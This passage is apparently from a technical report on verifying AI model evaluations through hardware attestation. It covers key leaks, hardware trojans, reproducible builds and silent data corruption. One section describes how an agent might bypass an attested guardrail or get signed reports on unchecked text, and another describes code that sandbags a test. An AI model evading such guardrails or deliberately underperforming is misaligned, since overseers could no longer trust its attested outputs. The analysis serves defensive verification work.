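Recovery from a leak depends on what leaked. If the attacker has only the key for an old version, an update can give the chip a new one. But Intel notes that nobody can change a processor's circuitry or key fuses after manufacture, so an update cannot fix a chip if a secret stored there has leaked. The vendor can revoke the chip's certificate if someone reports the theft, but a rival that has extracted the key from its own chip is unlikely to report it. After TEE.fail, a user named Elod asked on Intel's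 forum, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, which recovery mechanisms Intel supports for a stolen platform certification key and whether they need a full TCB recovery. Parties to an agreement that relies on attestation would need the answer before a leak happens.

### Reports in an archive

Suppose the testing body publishes M's score in 2026 and a regulator relies on it. In 2029, the vendor revokes the certificate of the chip that signed the report. The signature is still mathematically correct, but a verifier that checks the certificate's current status will reject the report. Whether the regulator should also reject the score depends on why the vendor revoked the certificate.

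| Reason for the withdrawal | Effect on the 2026 report |
|---|---|
| The processor reached the end of its support | None |
| The firmware had a flaw that already existed in 2026 | Doubt, depending on whether the rival could have known of it |
| The key leaked in 2028 | None, if someone can prove that the report is older than the leak |
| The key leaked at an unknown date | Doubt that may never go away |

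A trusted timestamp can supply the proof in the third case. The testing body sends a hash of the report to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs both. Someone who steals the chip's key in 2028 can forge a report and date it 2026, but cannot obtain a 2026 timestamp for it. The testing body knows from its own nonce that the report was new when it arrived, but the regulator cannot rely on that nonce, because a dishonest testing body with the stolen key could have invented the whole exchange later.

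The timestamping authority's key can also leak, or its certificate can expire. The testing body can get timestamps from two authorities in different countries, publish the hash in a public log, and get a new timestamp over the old one before the old certificate expires. It should do the same for the rest of the evidence: the certificates, the signed answers about their status, Intel's version data, NVIDIA's manifests and the agreed image. Otherwise, a verifier who finds the certificate invalid in 2029 can't confirm that it was valid on the day of the test.

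A timestamp does not help if the firmware was already flawed when the report was made. A report from an EPYC server on 1 October 2025 could have a valid timestamp and still come from firmware vulnerable to Fabricked. In that case the regulator may do better to have the test rerun. If the rival has kept the weights whose hash is in the old report, T can run on a repaired machine with the original questions, and a new score close to 71 would support the old one. Even if the rival has since learned the questions, it could not have trained those weights on them without changing the hash. For such a rerun to be possible, an agreement has to require developers to keep the weights of every tested model and the testing body to keep its questions.

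## Can attestation detect counterfeit or altered hardware?

The version numbers in an attestation report can show whether a machine has a firmware fix, but the report contains nothing comparable for the chip's circuits. A measurement is a hash of bytes, and a chip cannot read its own transistors and wires as bytes. Even if it could, it would have to use the circuits being checked, and altered circuits could return the expected value.

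Suppose someone had changed the design of the rival's processor so that it copied an enclave's decrypted data to memory the host can read. The processor would still load the agreed image, compute the right launch measurement and sign it with its genuine key, so all of the testing body's comparisons would succeed. Treating the processor as the root of trust means assuming that its hardware is unaltered, and the testing body can support that assumption only with what it knows about the firms that designed, made and delivered the processor.

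Outsiders know little about whether attestation can detect counterfeit or altered hardware. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem with using enclaves in AI governance, because users can't see chip makers' designs, factories or supply chains. Giving an inspector access to the factory would help, but everyone else would then have to trust the inspector.

### Four kinds of bad hardware

Attestation reliably catches only outright fakes. An imitation chip, or a program posing as one, has no manufacturer-certified key, so it cannot sign a report that passes the certificate check. A fake can still pass if a certified key leaks, if it forwards the request to a genuine chip, or if the manufacturer certifies a key outside any chip. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions as a way to bind a key to one chip. These derive the chip's identity from tiny random differences in its silicon,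 rather than from a burned-in key that someone might have copied.

Counterfeit chips do reach sensitive equipment. In 2010, the United States charged the chip broker VisionTech with selling fake chips, many of them meant for the brakes of high-speed trains, radar tracking in F-16 fighters and missile control systems. Attestation would expose a counterfeit of a part that normally has a certified key, but many of the smaller parts on a server board have no such key.

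A dealer can also sell a genuine chip under a false description, for example by printing the name of a more expensive model on it or by selling a heavily used chip as new. The chip's report would be valid in both cases. The buyer can easily catch a false model name by comparing the label with the hardware model in the GPU's report. The report doesn't include the chip's age, hours of use or previous owners. The chip's identifier helps only if the verifier has a record of where that chip has been.

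Someone could also add a component to the board or inside the package of a genuine chip. The processor and the GPU each sign a report that covers only themselves, so a device on the memory connection, like the one in TEE.fail, would not appear in either report. Attestation still gives some protection, because the link between the processor and the GPU is encrypted and the GPU's report covers the firmware stored on its board. An implant that replaced this firmware with a modified version should cause a mismatch. A component that only reads data from an unencrypted link, or cuts the power on command, would not change any measurement.

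The remaining case is a hardware trojan, a deliberate malicious change to a chip's circuitry made in design or manufacture. Most firms that design chips send the finished layout to a separate factory, called a foundry. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that someone who intercepted the layout files, or one employee with access to them, could swap a few parts without the whole foundry's cooperation. The foundry would then manufacture the altered chip as usual. The chip would receive a genuine key and pass attestation.

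### Trojans that researchers have built

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that a hardware trojan can be made without adding wires or transistors. They changed only the dopants, the impurities that give regions of silicon their electrical behaviour, in a few existing transistors. The wiring layers were unchanged, so the usual photographs of those layers would not reveal the trojan.

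"Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" describes alterations to two circuit designs, one of them derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces 128-bit numbers that nobody should be able to predict. In the altered design, only n of those bits were unpredictable to the attacker, who could choose n. With n = 32, a computer trying a billion possibilities a second would get through all 4.3 billion or so in just over four seconds. The altered design still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests from the US standards agency NIST. No one had reported a hardware trojan in practice when the paper appeared, and the researchers worked on their own design, not on Intel's chips.

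A generator like this would undermine the exchange over T and M without affecting the report. The confidential virtual machine creates its key pair from random numbers, so whoever altered the generator could guess the private key and decrypt the testing body's questions and the rival's weights.

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, went further and had an altered processor manufactured. It was a small open-source design made with 65-nanometre technology (the number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer). The added circuit took up less than 0.08 per cent of the chip. When an ordinary program performed an unusual sequence of operations, the circuit gave that program the processor's highest privileges. This worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five benchmark programs, run at the same temperatures, never triggered the circuit.

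Testing would probably have missed the A2 trojan. One commonly proposed test compares a suspect chip's power draw with that of a known good chip. Becker and colleagues say such comparisons can find trojans only down to about a thousandth or ten-thousandth of the size of the design. In simulation, the A2 circuit drew at most half a microwatt, roughly one part in 40,000 of the processor's draw of around 20 milliwatts.

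Yang and colleagues had an easier task than a foundry attacker would, because they laid out the processor themselves and knew what each wire did. They think a foundry attacker could work this out from the layout with more effort. Their processor was also far simpler than an Intel or AMD server chip. Still, the experiment shows that a triggered trojan can work in real silicon and stay inactive in ordinary use. On a server with a comparable trojan, the host could run the trigger program outside the enclave, where no measurement would cover it.

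### Comparing a chip with its layout

The most direct way to look for such changes is to grind a chip down, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this in 2023 on four chips from four manufacturing generations. They could not alter finished chips, so they altered the layouts and searched for the differences without knowing their locations. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they found 37 of 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the newest chip, at 28 nanometres, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells (the small standard circuits designers build chips from).

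The search also produced about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or one in 3,000. That is a good rate for small chips. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms, and a person spending one minute on each would need more than two and a half working years to check them.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to test whether better microscopes would solve the problem. They combined 50 examples of each type of cell into a model, which removed most of the noise. They then compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions. A score of 1 means that their method cannot tell the two cells apart.

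| Generation | Changes missed in 2023 | Average similarity of pairs | Pairs with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 0.373 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 0.5 | 5 |

Their improved method found every change from the 2023 test, but that test used cells chosen more or less at random. A knowledgeable attacker would replace a cell with one that looks similar. To show what this could achieve, the team altered the design of a small processor so that its privilege check always passed, which took three substitutions at 65 nanometres and two at 28. They did not manufacture either version, but their designs used the same cell libraries as the photographed chips, so they could work out from the existing images what an inspector would see.

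This trojan would be easy to notice in use because any program that tried a forbidden operation would succeed. A version with a hidden trigger would need many more substitutions. The scores also apply only to this set of images, taken from the back of the chip. *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* had already reported in 2014 that a sharper method, using an electron microscope or a focused ion beam, could reveal the supposedly invisible dopant changes of Becker and colleagues, at least on a chip made for the experiment. Dorschel and colleagues expect imaging a whole chip this way to be costly and hard to do uniformly.

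AI server chips come from much newer generations than 28 nanometres. The table gives some reason to expect them to be harder to inspect, but it does not show a steady trend. The three older generations score about the same, and the 40-nanometre library had the fewest very similar pairs. The jump at 28 nanometres might come from the particular library used at that size.

### The dispute over the H20

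In 2025, the Chinese government publicly raised this kind of suspicion about the H20, an AI GPU that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export rules. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain what it called "backdoor security risks" in the chip and to submit documents, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). The regulator said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown.

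Part of the background was the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require advanced AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Representative Bill Foster said that many existing chips, including NVIDIA's, already had the technology, according to *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*, a Vietnamese news report from dientuungdung.vn. A social media account thought to have close ties to Chinese state television then claimed that hardware backdoors could shut down NVIDIA's H20 chip remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoors, as dientuungdung.vn reported in *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*.

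The accusation conflated a known feature with a hidden one. A chip that can help to establish its location does not necessarily have a secret function, and Foster, as reported, did not suggest that it does. A demonstration that other laboratories could repeat, such as a command that stopped an H20, could have proved the accusation. The regulator's statement, as TRT World quotes it, describes no such test.

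Hardly any evidence could have cleared NVIDIA completely. Design documents cannot show that the silicon matches them. Tests cover only the conditions someone thought to try, and the benchmark programs never set off the A2 trojan. Attestation would compare the chip's firmware with values that NVIDIA itself publishes. A microscope comparison would need NVIDIA's confidential layout, and even a match would not rule out a backdoor in the layout itself. Operators can do more to limit the damage from a backdoor than to rule one out. A chip on a network with no outside connection can't send out its location or receive a shutdown command from outside, but a trojan could still act on a timer or on a pattern in its input.

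The trade continued. In December 2025, Donald Trump gave NVIDIA permission to sell China the more powerful H200. By 2026, the company was selling only small amounts because Beijing was slow to approve buyers, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Fear of backdoors or a wish to favour Chinese chip makers might explain the delay. Parts of China's defence sector still seem willing to buy. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of NVIDIA's listed Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that the United States has blacklisted for military ties. Some of the tenders specified NVIDIA chips, but the records show awards, not deliveries, and some may predate the dispute.

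NVIDIA has since confirmed that it is working on a tool to locate its chips, and it had not yet released the tool when Tom's Hardware published *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* in 2026. An openly announced tool is easier to examine than a hidden circuit, but it is unlikely to reassure a government that already objected to tracking.

### What the two sides could do

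They could inspect a sample. If 1 per cent of a large batch of chips have a trojan and inspectors destroy n of them, the chance of examining at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If one chip in 100 is altered, a random sample of 50 has a 39 per cent chance of including an altered chip, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. At an assumed 30,000 dollars a chip, 300 chips would cost 9 million dollars, not counting the cost of inspection. An attacker would benefit from altering only part of a batch, and *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope* (2022) warns that a foundry could do so with a separate set of masks, the templates for printing chips, if the target were valuable enough. If only one chip in 10,000 is altered, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including one. Methods that leave chips intact would allow inspectors to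 check every chip, but Dorschel and colleagues report that these either need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, or produce images with too little detail.

For a single test, the testing body can inspect the chips that ran it instead of a sample. T runs on one processor and one GPU, so inspectors could seal the server beforehand and take both chips apart after the score arrives. This would destroy the chips, so the testing body could not rerun T on the same hardware. The inspectors would also have to recognise a trojan in a recent-generation chip, which nobody has shown they can do.

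Seals and tamper-evident packaging are cheaper. They protect against a component added in transit or in the rival's building if inspectors examine the board before sealing it and return to check the seal. They cannot reveal changes the foundry made beforehand. Tamper-proof enclosures for whole servers are not ready to buy, and Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing them among the open problems.

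Supply-chain records could link each chip's identifier to a signed entry for every handover, from the factory to the data centre. This would expose many relabelled and reused chips, and would mostly require paperwork for each chip. The H200 and B300 cases suggest limits to how far such paperwork can be trusted. The Business Times reports that the US Commerce Department cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 servers, although the building at its listed address was an empty shell. Tom's Hardware reports that an Israeli security firm found 32 B300 GPUs, which US rules bar from China, in the network of the state-owned China Telecom. Those chips are genuine as far as anyone has said, so their attestation reports would presumably pass. Records also start when the chip leaves the foundry, so they cannot reveal a trojan already inside it.

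The two sides could also require chips from different makers to produce the same result. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on vendors based in one country is probably unacceptable for a treaty, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. Suppose T ran on two systems, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a trojan that could falsify the score. There would be a 0.25 per cent chance that both contained one, and the attackers would also have to choose the same false score. But the chances are not independent if one foundry makes both sets of chips, as TSMC in Taiwan does for AMD and NVIDIA. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone at the shared foundry has altered both, the risk is at least 1 per cent, even though the brands differ.

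This remedy makes secrecy harder to protect, because the rival would have to load M's weights onto both systems, and a trojan in either could leak them. If each system has a 5 per cent chance of containing such a trojan, the chance of exposure rises to almost 10 per cent. The rival might also refuse to put its weights on any chip from the testing body's country, which is the reason for bringing in a second maker. Running T twice at least doubles the cost, and honest chips of different designs can give results that differ in the last digits, so the two sides would need to agree in advance how much difference to allow.

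Several proposals would instead move the trust to a smaller device. Baker and colleagues suggest using devices vetted by both sides to monitor the data passing between AI chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose purpose-built verification hardware in data centres, together with one data centre that all parties have checked. They think such a system could be possible within a few years if states made a serious effort. Open designs for security chips, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, already exist, and Gloria Z notes that some are in commercial products. An open design lets both sides read what the circuit should do, while comparing a chip with a confidential layout does not. However, Baker and colleagues still list checking a scanned chip against its design code as an unsolved problem.

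A device that only records and checks traffic might not need the newest manufacturing process. The parties could have it made at 65 or 90 nanometres, where the 2023 inspection found every change, and leave look-alike cells out of the design, as Dorschel and colleagues recommend. They expect this to have little effect on the chip's size or speed. The AI chips themselves would be no easier to inspect, and the traffic between them may be too fast for a device made with such old technology.

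## Does a matching hash show that the software does what is claimed?

If the chips in the rival's server are genuine and unaltered, the testing body has a trustworthy hash of the software image. But the hash only identifies the file and doesn't show whether the program works correctly. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, traces this point to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble and writes that the verifier can confirm only that "something with this digest is running".

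A matching hash supports a claim about behaviour only if the testing body establishes that the image was built from source code it has read, and that this code does what its authors say. Attestation shows neither. If the rival built the image, it could have added a line that changes the score, and if the testing body built it, it could have added one that sends out M's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that when one party controls the build, the others lose their assurance even if everyone has read the source.

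### From source code to image

The most direct remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same file, byte for byte. Each side builds the image on its own machines, and they compare hashes. If the hashes match, neither side has secretly added anything to the image.

Ordinary builds are rarely reproducible. Compilers may write the date or the name of the working folder into the file, and a build that downloads the newest version of a library gives a different result once that library is updated. Compiling the programs, assembling them into a container, and packaging the container for the enclave all have to be reproducible.

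Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tested 115 active enclave projects from a GitHub list and two cloud marketplaces. Only 27 published both their source code and something to compare a build with. The researchers compiled 25 of these and reproduced the published measurement for ten, three of them only after the developers supplied missing details. The other 105 projects, or 91 per cent, were not reproducible. Many of the 115 were academic prototypes, but only 12 per cent of the rest were reproducible.

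The known causes of failure were mostly mundane. For Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, the missing detail was the name of the folder where Microsoft's build server compiled it. Enclave versions of NGINX and MongoDB create a new certificate during each build, so no two builds match. Secret Network advertises contracts that others can't view, but its SGX software contains a signature made with an undisclosed key, so outsiders can't check that the software matches the public source. Its newer AMD version was reproducible. The causes of 11 of the 17 failures among the 27 projects remain unknown because the developers did not reply.

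Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers, only one of whom called reproducibility a priority. Another said companies "know this is a problem, but they don't care about this". One project had assigned an employee to work on reproducibility full-time for five or six weeks, which is a reasonable amount of work for a test that a treaty depends on. Tools such as Nix and Bazel, which fix every input by its hash, may help. Three of the seven commercial projects that used such tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no stated build system, though developers who choose these tools probably already care more about reproducibility.

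Matching builds do not rule out tampering, because both sides may use the same compromised compiler and get the same compromised file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that enclave build tools were being downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have replaced them. T's image also needs closed-source NVIDIA libraries. Both sides can confirm that they have the files NVIDIA publishes, but they cannot rebuild them from source.

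### Trusted builders and public logs

Someone who rebuilds software needs the complete set of build tools, an environment without random variation, and about as much computing power as the original builder, according to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026). A small treaty secretariat might lack these and could instead rely on a trusted builder, a service such as GitHub Actions that compiles the code and signs a record of what it built. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that records under SLSA, a common framework for build security, name the source repository and the build environment but do not trace how the file travelled afterwards. This gap matters little for T, because the launch measurement covers the file that arrived. The secretariat would still have to trust the service, and a rival of the United States might not accept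 GitHub because an American company owns it.

An attested build moves that trust to hardware by running the compiler in an enclave. *Kettle* (2026) does this on AMD and Intel processors. Kettle's own image is reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it and check its measurement, and the programs Kettle compiles need not be reproducible. An attested build adds a second enclave that is as exposed to stolen signing keys as the first, so Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the machine.

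A public log of releases lets the publisher add entries, but nobody can remove one without being detected. Gloria Z explains that such a log can stop a provider from preparing a backdoored release for one targeted user. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that an attempt to weaken the privacy guarantee either stop the system or become publicly discoverable.

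A log shows that a release exists and who published it, but not whether the release is good. Someone also has to monitor the log, and in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), users of Sigstore, a signing service with a public log, complained about the manual effort this takes. Outsiders who monitor a log may still be unable to match an entry to source code. Hess and colleagues listed the lack of reproducible images among their findings on WhatsApp's service because it hindered third-party review.

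The parties also need to agree on who publishes the reference values. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a conflict of interest if the agency under scrutiny maintains its own list of approved hashes. For T, both sides could sign the agreed value before the test and record it in a log that neither controls.

### When the code is secret

An AI laboratory may regard its inference engine, the program that runs the model, as a trade secret. The testing body then has nothing to read or rebuild. Imamura proposes auditing such code inside an enclave and joining three signed statements:

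- A build enclave certifies that source code with hash s produced an image with measurement m.
- An audit enclave certifies that source code with hash s received verdict v from a stated set of tools.
- The running machine reports measurement m.

The running software therefore came from source code that received verdict v, and the verifier sees only hashes and the verdict. The build and audit programs have to be public, or the verifier would be trusting whoever wrote them.

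Imamura's prototype shows that the audit step can work on a small scale. It checks a Python script for syntax errors and scans it with Bandit, a tool that looks for insecure patterns. An audit can catch only what its tools can detect. If the rival's engine recognised T's questions and made M answer them badly, a scanner like Bandit would probably find nothing, because code that does this need not contain any insecure patterns.

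The developer can also choose which verdicts to show. Suppose an AI code reviewer catches a hidden function in 90 per cent of runs, and the outcome varies independently from run to run. A developer who runs it 20 times has a chance of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

of getting at least one clean verdict to present. Imamura's remedy is for the verifier to prescribe the audit's configuration. For a reviewer with random variation, the testing body should also choose the random seed, and only after the rival has committed to the hash of its source. Otherwise the rival could change a comment in the code and try again.

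The rival could avoid much of this by keeping only the weights secret and running them on a public engine, as in the exchange over T and M. This may not work if M's design needs private code or runs much more slowly without it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest sharing source code only among the parties, so each can audit it without making it public. Gloria Z suspects that judging whether an inference system is correct may be too hard for someone who sees only part of it.

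### Ordinary bugs

Code that everyone has read can still contain a mistake, and attestation covers the mistake along with the rest of the image. Suppose T asks multiple-choice questions and takes the first capital letter from A to D in each answer as M's choice. When M writes "A closer look suggests C", T records A. If M gets 83 of every 100 questions right and T misreads 12 of those 83 answers, the score is 71. Both sides can rebuild the image, the hashes will match, and every rerun will give a signed score of about 71.

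Flaws in libraries can let data take control of the program that reads it. Even if T refuses weights files that can contain code, a program still has to read the numbers. If that program has a memory error, a specially made weights file could take over T from inside the enclave and falsify the score. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name bugs in reading parameters or data among the main risks inside an enclave, along with flaws in the kernel and in core libraries such as PyTorch. They add that the host can attack programs in the enclave by posing as a server that those programs connect to.

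After both sides fix such a bug, the old image still attests correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can start a retired, vulnerable enclave program if the service that releases decryption keys still accepts it. Both sides should therefore stop accepting the old hash as soon as they adopt the new one. Reproducible builds also require developers to publish the source of a fix at once. A developer interviewed by Wilde and colleagues said that this shows attackers the flaw before users have installed the fix.

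### A valid proof that a weak check ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a valid proof can fall far short of the assurance a user wants. The system is for AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan, call tools and reply to messages. A developer may claim that a guardrail, a filter against harmful or false output, checks everything the agent writes, but a user who chats with the agent remotely cannot tell whether it does.

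One system runs an open-source guardrail and a program that enforces it in an Amazon Nitro enclave. Nitro enclaves rely on Amazon's hypervisor, so users must trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. The launch measurement covers both the guardrail and the enforcing program, but not the developer's private agent, which the enclave loads afterwards. Inside the enclave, the agent can reach a language model only through a proxy that applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with GPT-5.1 as the model.

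The enclave ties the agent's response r to the user's message x much as T ties a score to its questions, by putting a hash of both in the report:

d = Hash(x, r)

If d and the measurement both match, the response came from an enclave running that guardrail.

They then simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification caught every change. This is good evidence that they implemented the checks correctly, though hashes and signatures should catch such changes. No trial involved an agent that tried to fool the guardrail or get around it.

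Running in the enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25 to 38 per cent slower, and each report took about a tenth of a second to produce. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the enclave must hold the whole system in memory.

The guardrails were much less reliable than the proof. One used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On ToxicChat, a public collection of chat messages, it caught 54 per cent of unsafe items (a recall of 0.54), and 41 per cent of the items it flagged were harmless (a precision of 0.59). If an agent with this guardrail wrote 1,000 unsafe responses and the recall rate held, about 460 would reach users, each with a valid proof. A second guardrail, which checked facts by searching the web, caught 81 per cent of false statements.

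Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the proof as proof of safety. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can test the agent's harmful output against a copy until it gets through. They also warn that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail entirely. The enclave has a small attestation server that signs whatever data it receives, so such an agent might request a signed report on text the guardrail never checked. They suggest restricting the private part of the agent to prompts, which contain no executable code.

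The enclave called Llama Guard through OpenRouter, an outside service, so the proof covers the request and the use of the reply but not the model that produced the reply. A version for Telegram leaves the user's message out of the hash, so a developer could show a genuine, attested "No" beside a question that the agent never received.

### What the testing body has to check first

T is in the same position as the guardrail. A valid report shows that T ran, and if T is a weak test, the report is proof that a weak test ran. Before relying on the score, the testing body needs to have done the following:

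1. It has rebuilt the image from source on its own machines and obtained the agreed hash. For closed parts, it has compared the hash with that of the vendor's published file.
2. It has read T's scoring code and run it on answers that people have marked by hand.
3. It has read the code that handles anything the rival supplies, including the weights and network messages, and tested it with deliberately malformed files.
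4. It has found every program in the image that can request a report.
5. It has read the inference engine, or at least run a public model on it and compared the answers with those from another engine.
6. It has checked the version of every library against published flaws and removed older images from its list of accepted hashes.
7. It has confirmed that the image fixes every setting that affects the score, since an input left out of the measurement could undo the rest.

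Nobody will read the whole Linux kernel for one score, so the testing body can spend its time on T's own code and any other code that handles the rival's data, and rely on wider public scrutiny for the rest. The rival has reason to do similar work, because a bug in the image could expose the rival's weights.

After each security patch, both sides have to rebuild the image and review whatever the patch touched. If they patch shortly before the test to block known exploits, they have less time to find a mistake in the patch. They could agree to postpone the test if it needs a patch within, say, the last three days, rather than accept an image that nobody has reviewed.

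## Can an attested machine still compute the wrong answer?

Even if the testing body has rebuilt the image and read T's code without finding a mistake, and the rival's GPU is genuine and unaltered, the GPU can still multiply two numbers and get the wrong product. Engineers use the term "silent data corruption" for a wrong result that raises no error. Google's customer notice *Silent Data Corruption* gives the example of a processor that computes 1 + 1 as 3, with no sign of trouble unless the software checks.

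The attestation report from such a machine is valid, because the processor hashed the right image at startup, its key is genuine and the nonce is new. If the GPU then corrupts some of M's answers, T may compute a score of 68 where a sound GPU would have led to 71. The processor signs the hash over the 68 as it would any other, and all of the testing body's checks pass. A fault in the attestation step does less harm, because a wrong hash or signature would fail the check and the testing body would reject a machine that is running the right software.

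### How a chip comes to miscalculate

Chip makers test every chip, but testing one for more than a few minutes is usually impractical on a production line, according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google. Some defective chips pass the tests. A few give wrong results from the first day, while others start after weeks or months of use.

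Whether a defect shows also depends on the conditions. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage, so a marginal circuit may finish in time at one voltage but slightly too late at a lower one. Temperature, clock frequency and the numbers being computed matter too. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a processor at Facebook that computed 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of about 156. That processor could have passed a test that multiplied other numbers.

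Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's language-model training clusters. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in testing before deployment. Another quarter appeared within two months, and 40 per cent after about a year. The GPU vendor's analysis pointed to electrical stress from heavy computation, which gradually changes circuit resistance, so Zheng and colleagues attribute the defects more to wear than to manufacturing. Mitra and colleagues count late failures as manufacturing defects that take time to surface, because they usually occur long before a chip should wear out. On either account, a GPU that passed every test on installation may be faulty by the time it runs T.

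Someone who controls the machine can also induce such faults on purpose, for example by disturbing the chip's supply voltage.

### What the fleet studies found

Engineers long worried mainly about cosmic rays flipping bits, which they modelled at about one fault per million devices. In 2021, Dixit and colleagues reported on more than 18 months of monitoring at Facebook and tests on hundreds of thousands of machines. The same year, Google engineers reported that a small subset of the company's processors gave wrong answers on some rarely used instructions. Facebook's parent company, Meta (2025), now estimates silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices.

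For Google's later figures, Mitra and colleagues first counted the chips that Google had to replace because a defect had escaped the factory's tests, about 5,000 per million. They then ran long tests on some of these to see which corrupted data silently, and estimated that about 1,000 chips per million do. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms. Mitra and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because their tests cannot exercise every circuit with every value.

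They also measured how often AI chips known to be defective go wrong. In real training jobs, with checks on 1 per cent of the running time, these chips produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours, or about one for every 45 days of checked computing. Faulty CPUs had a similar median of 820,000.

Silent data corruption also occurs in large training runs. Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3 covered 54 days on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts the number of unexpected interruptions at 419, and *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) says Meta attributed six of them to silent corruption. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Both figures include only the corruption that somebody noticed.

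### The odds for one test and for one training run

If each chip has a probability p of corrupting a result in any given hour, the chance of at least one corruption over N chips and H hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × H)

A rough value for p can be estimated from Google's figures. If one chip in 1,000 is defective, and a defective chip makes about 0.0009 errors an hour, the average over all chips is about one error per million chip-hours. The table also shows values ten times lower and ten times higher.

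| Job | Chip-hours | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: 1 GPU for 8 hours | 8 | 0.00008% | 0.0008% | 0.008% |
| Larger evaluation: 64 GPUs for 24 hours | 1,536 | 0.015% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Small training run: 1,000 GPUs for 100 hours | 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Llama 3 snapshot: 16,384 GPUs for 54 days | 21.2 million | 88% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

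At a rate of one in a million, the long run would have about 21 corruptions on average. Meta attributed six interruptions to corruption, which is in the same range given that many corruptions don't interrupt a run.

The formula wrongly treats every chip-hour as a separate draw. Faults come repeatedly from a few bad chips, and some of those chips fail far more often than others. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the job that had exposed each defective GPU, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others about once in 100 million replays. If T ran on one of the worst, its score would almost certainly contain errors. The risk for T is therefore somewhere between 1 in 125,000 and about 1 in 1,000, the chance of being assigned a defective GPU at all. That is still small compared with the chance that the rival cheats, but a regulator who relies on thousands of attested scores should expect a few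 from faulty machines.

### What corruption does to a model

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 server nodes that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they corrupted data. They paired each with a healthy node and trained identical models on both. They had set up the software so that healthy nodes always produced bit-for-bit identical results, which meant that any difference came from the hardware.

In one experiment, 12 of the 15 nodes made errors. On the worst, nearly 3 per cent of the attention layers' output values were wrong, while on another, fewer than one in a trillion were. The errors in the gradients, the numbers used to adjust a model's weights, never exceeded 5.1 per cent of the gradients' size. During training from scratch, the loss (the usual measure of a model's errors) looked the same on bad nodes as on good ones, even as the weights drifted apart.

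They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on question-answering tasks. Most of the resulting models did about as well as those from healthy nodes, and disagreed with them no more than a model trained with its data in a different random order would. The exception came from Node 6, where a late spike in the loss left a model that scored zero on a test on which the healthy version scored 91 per cent.

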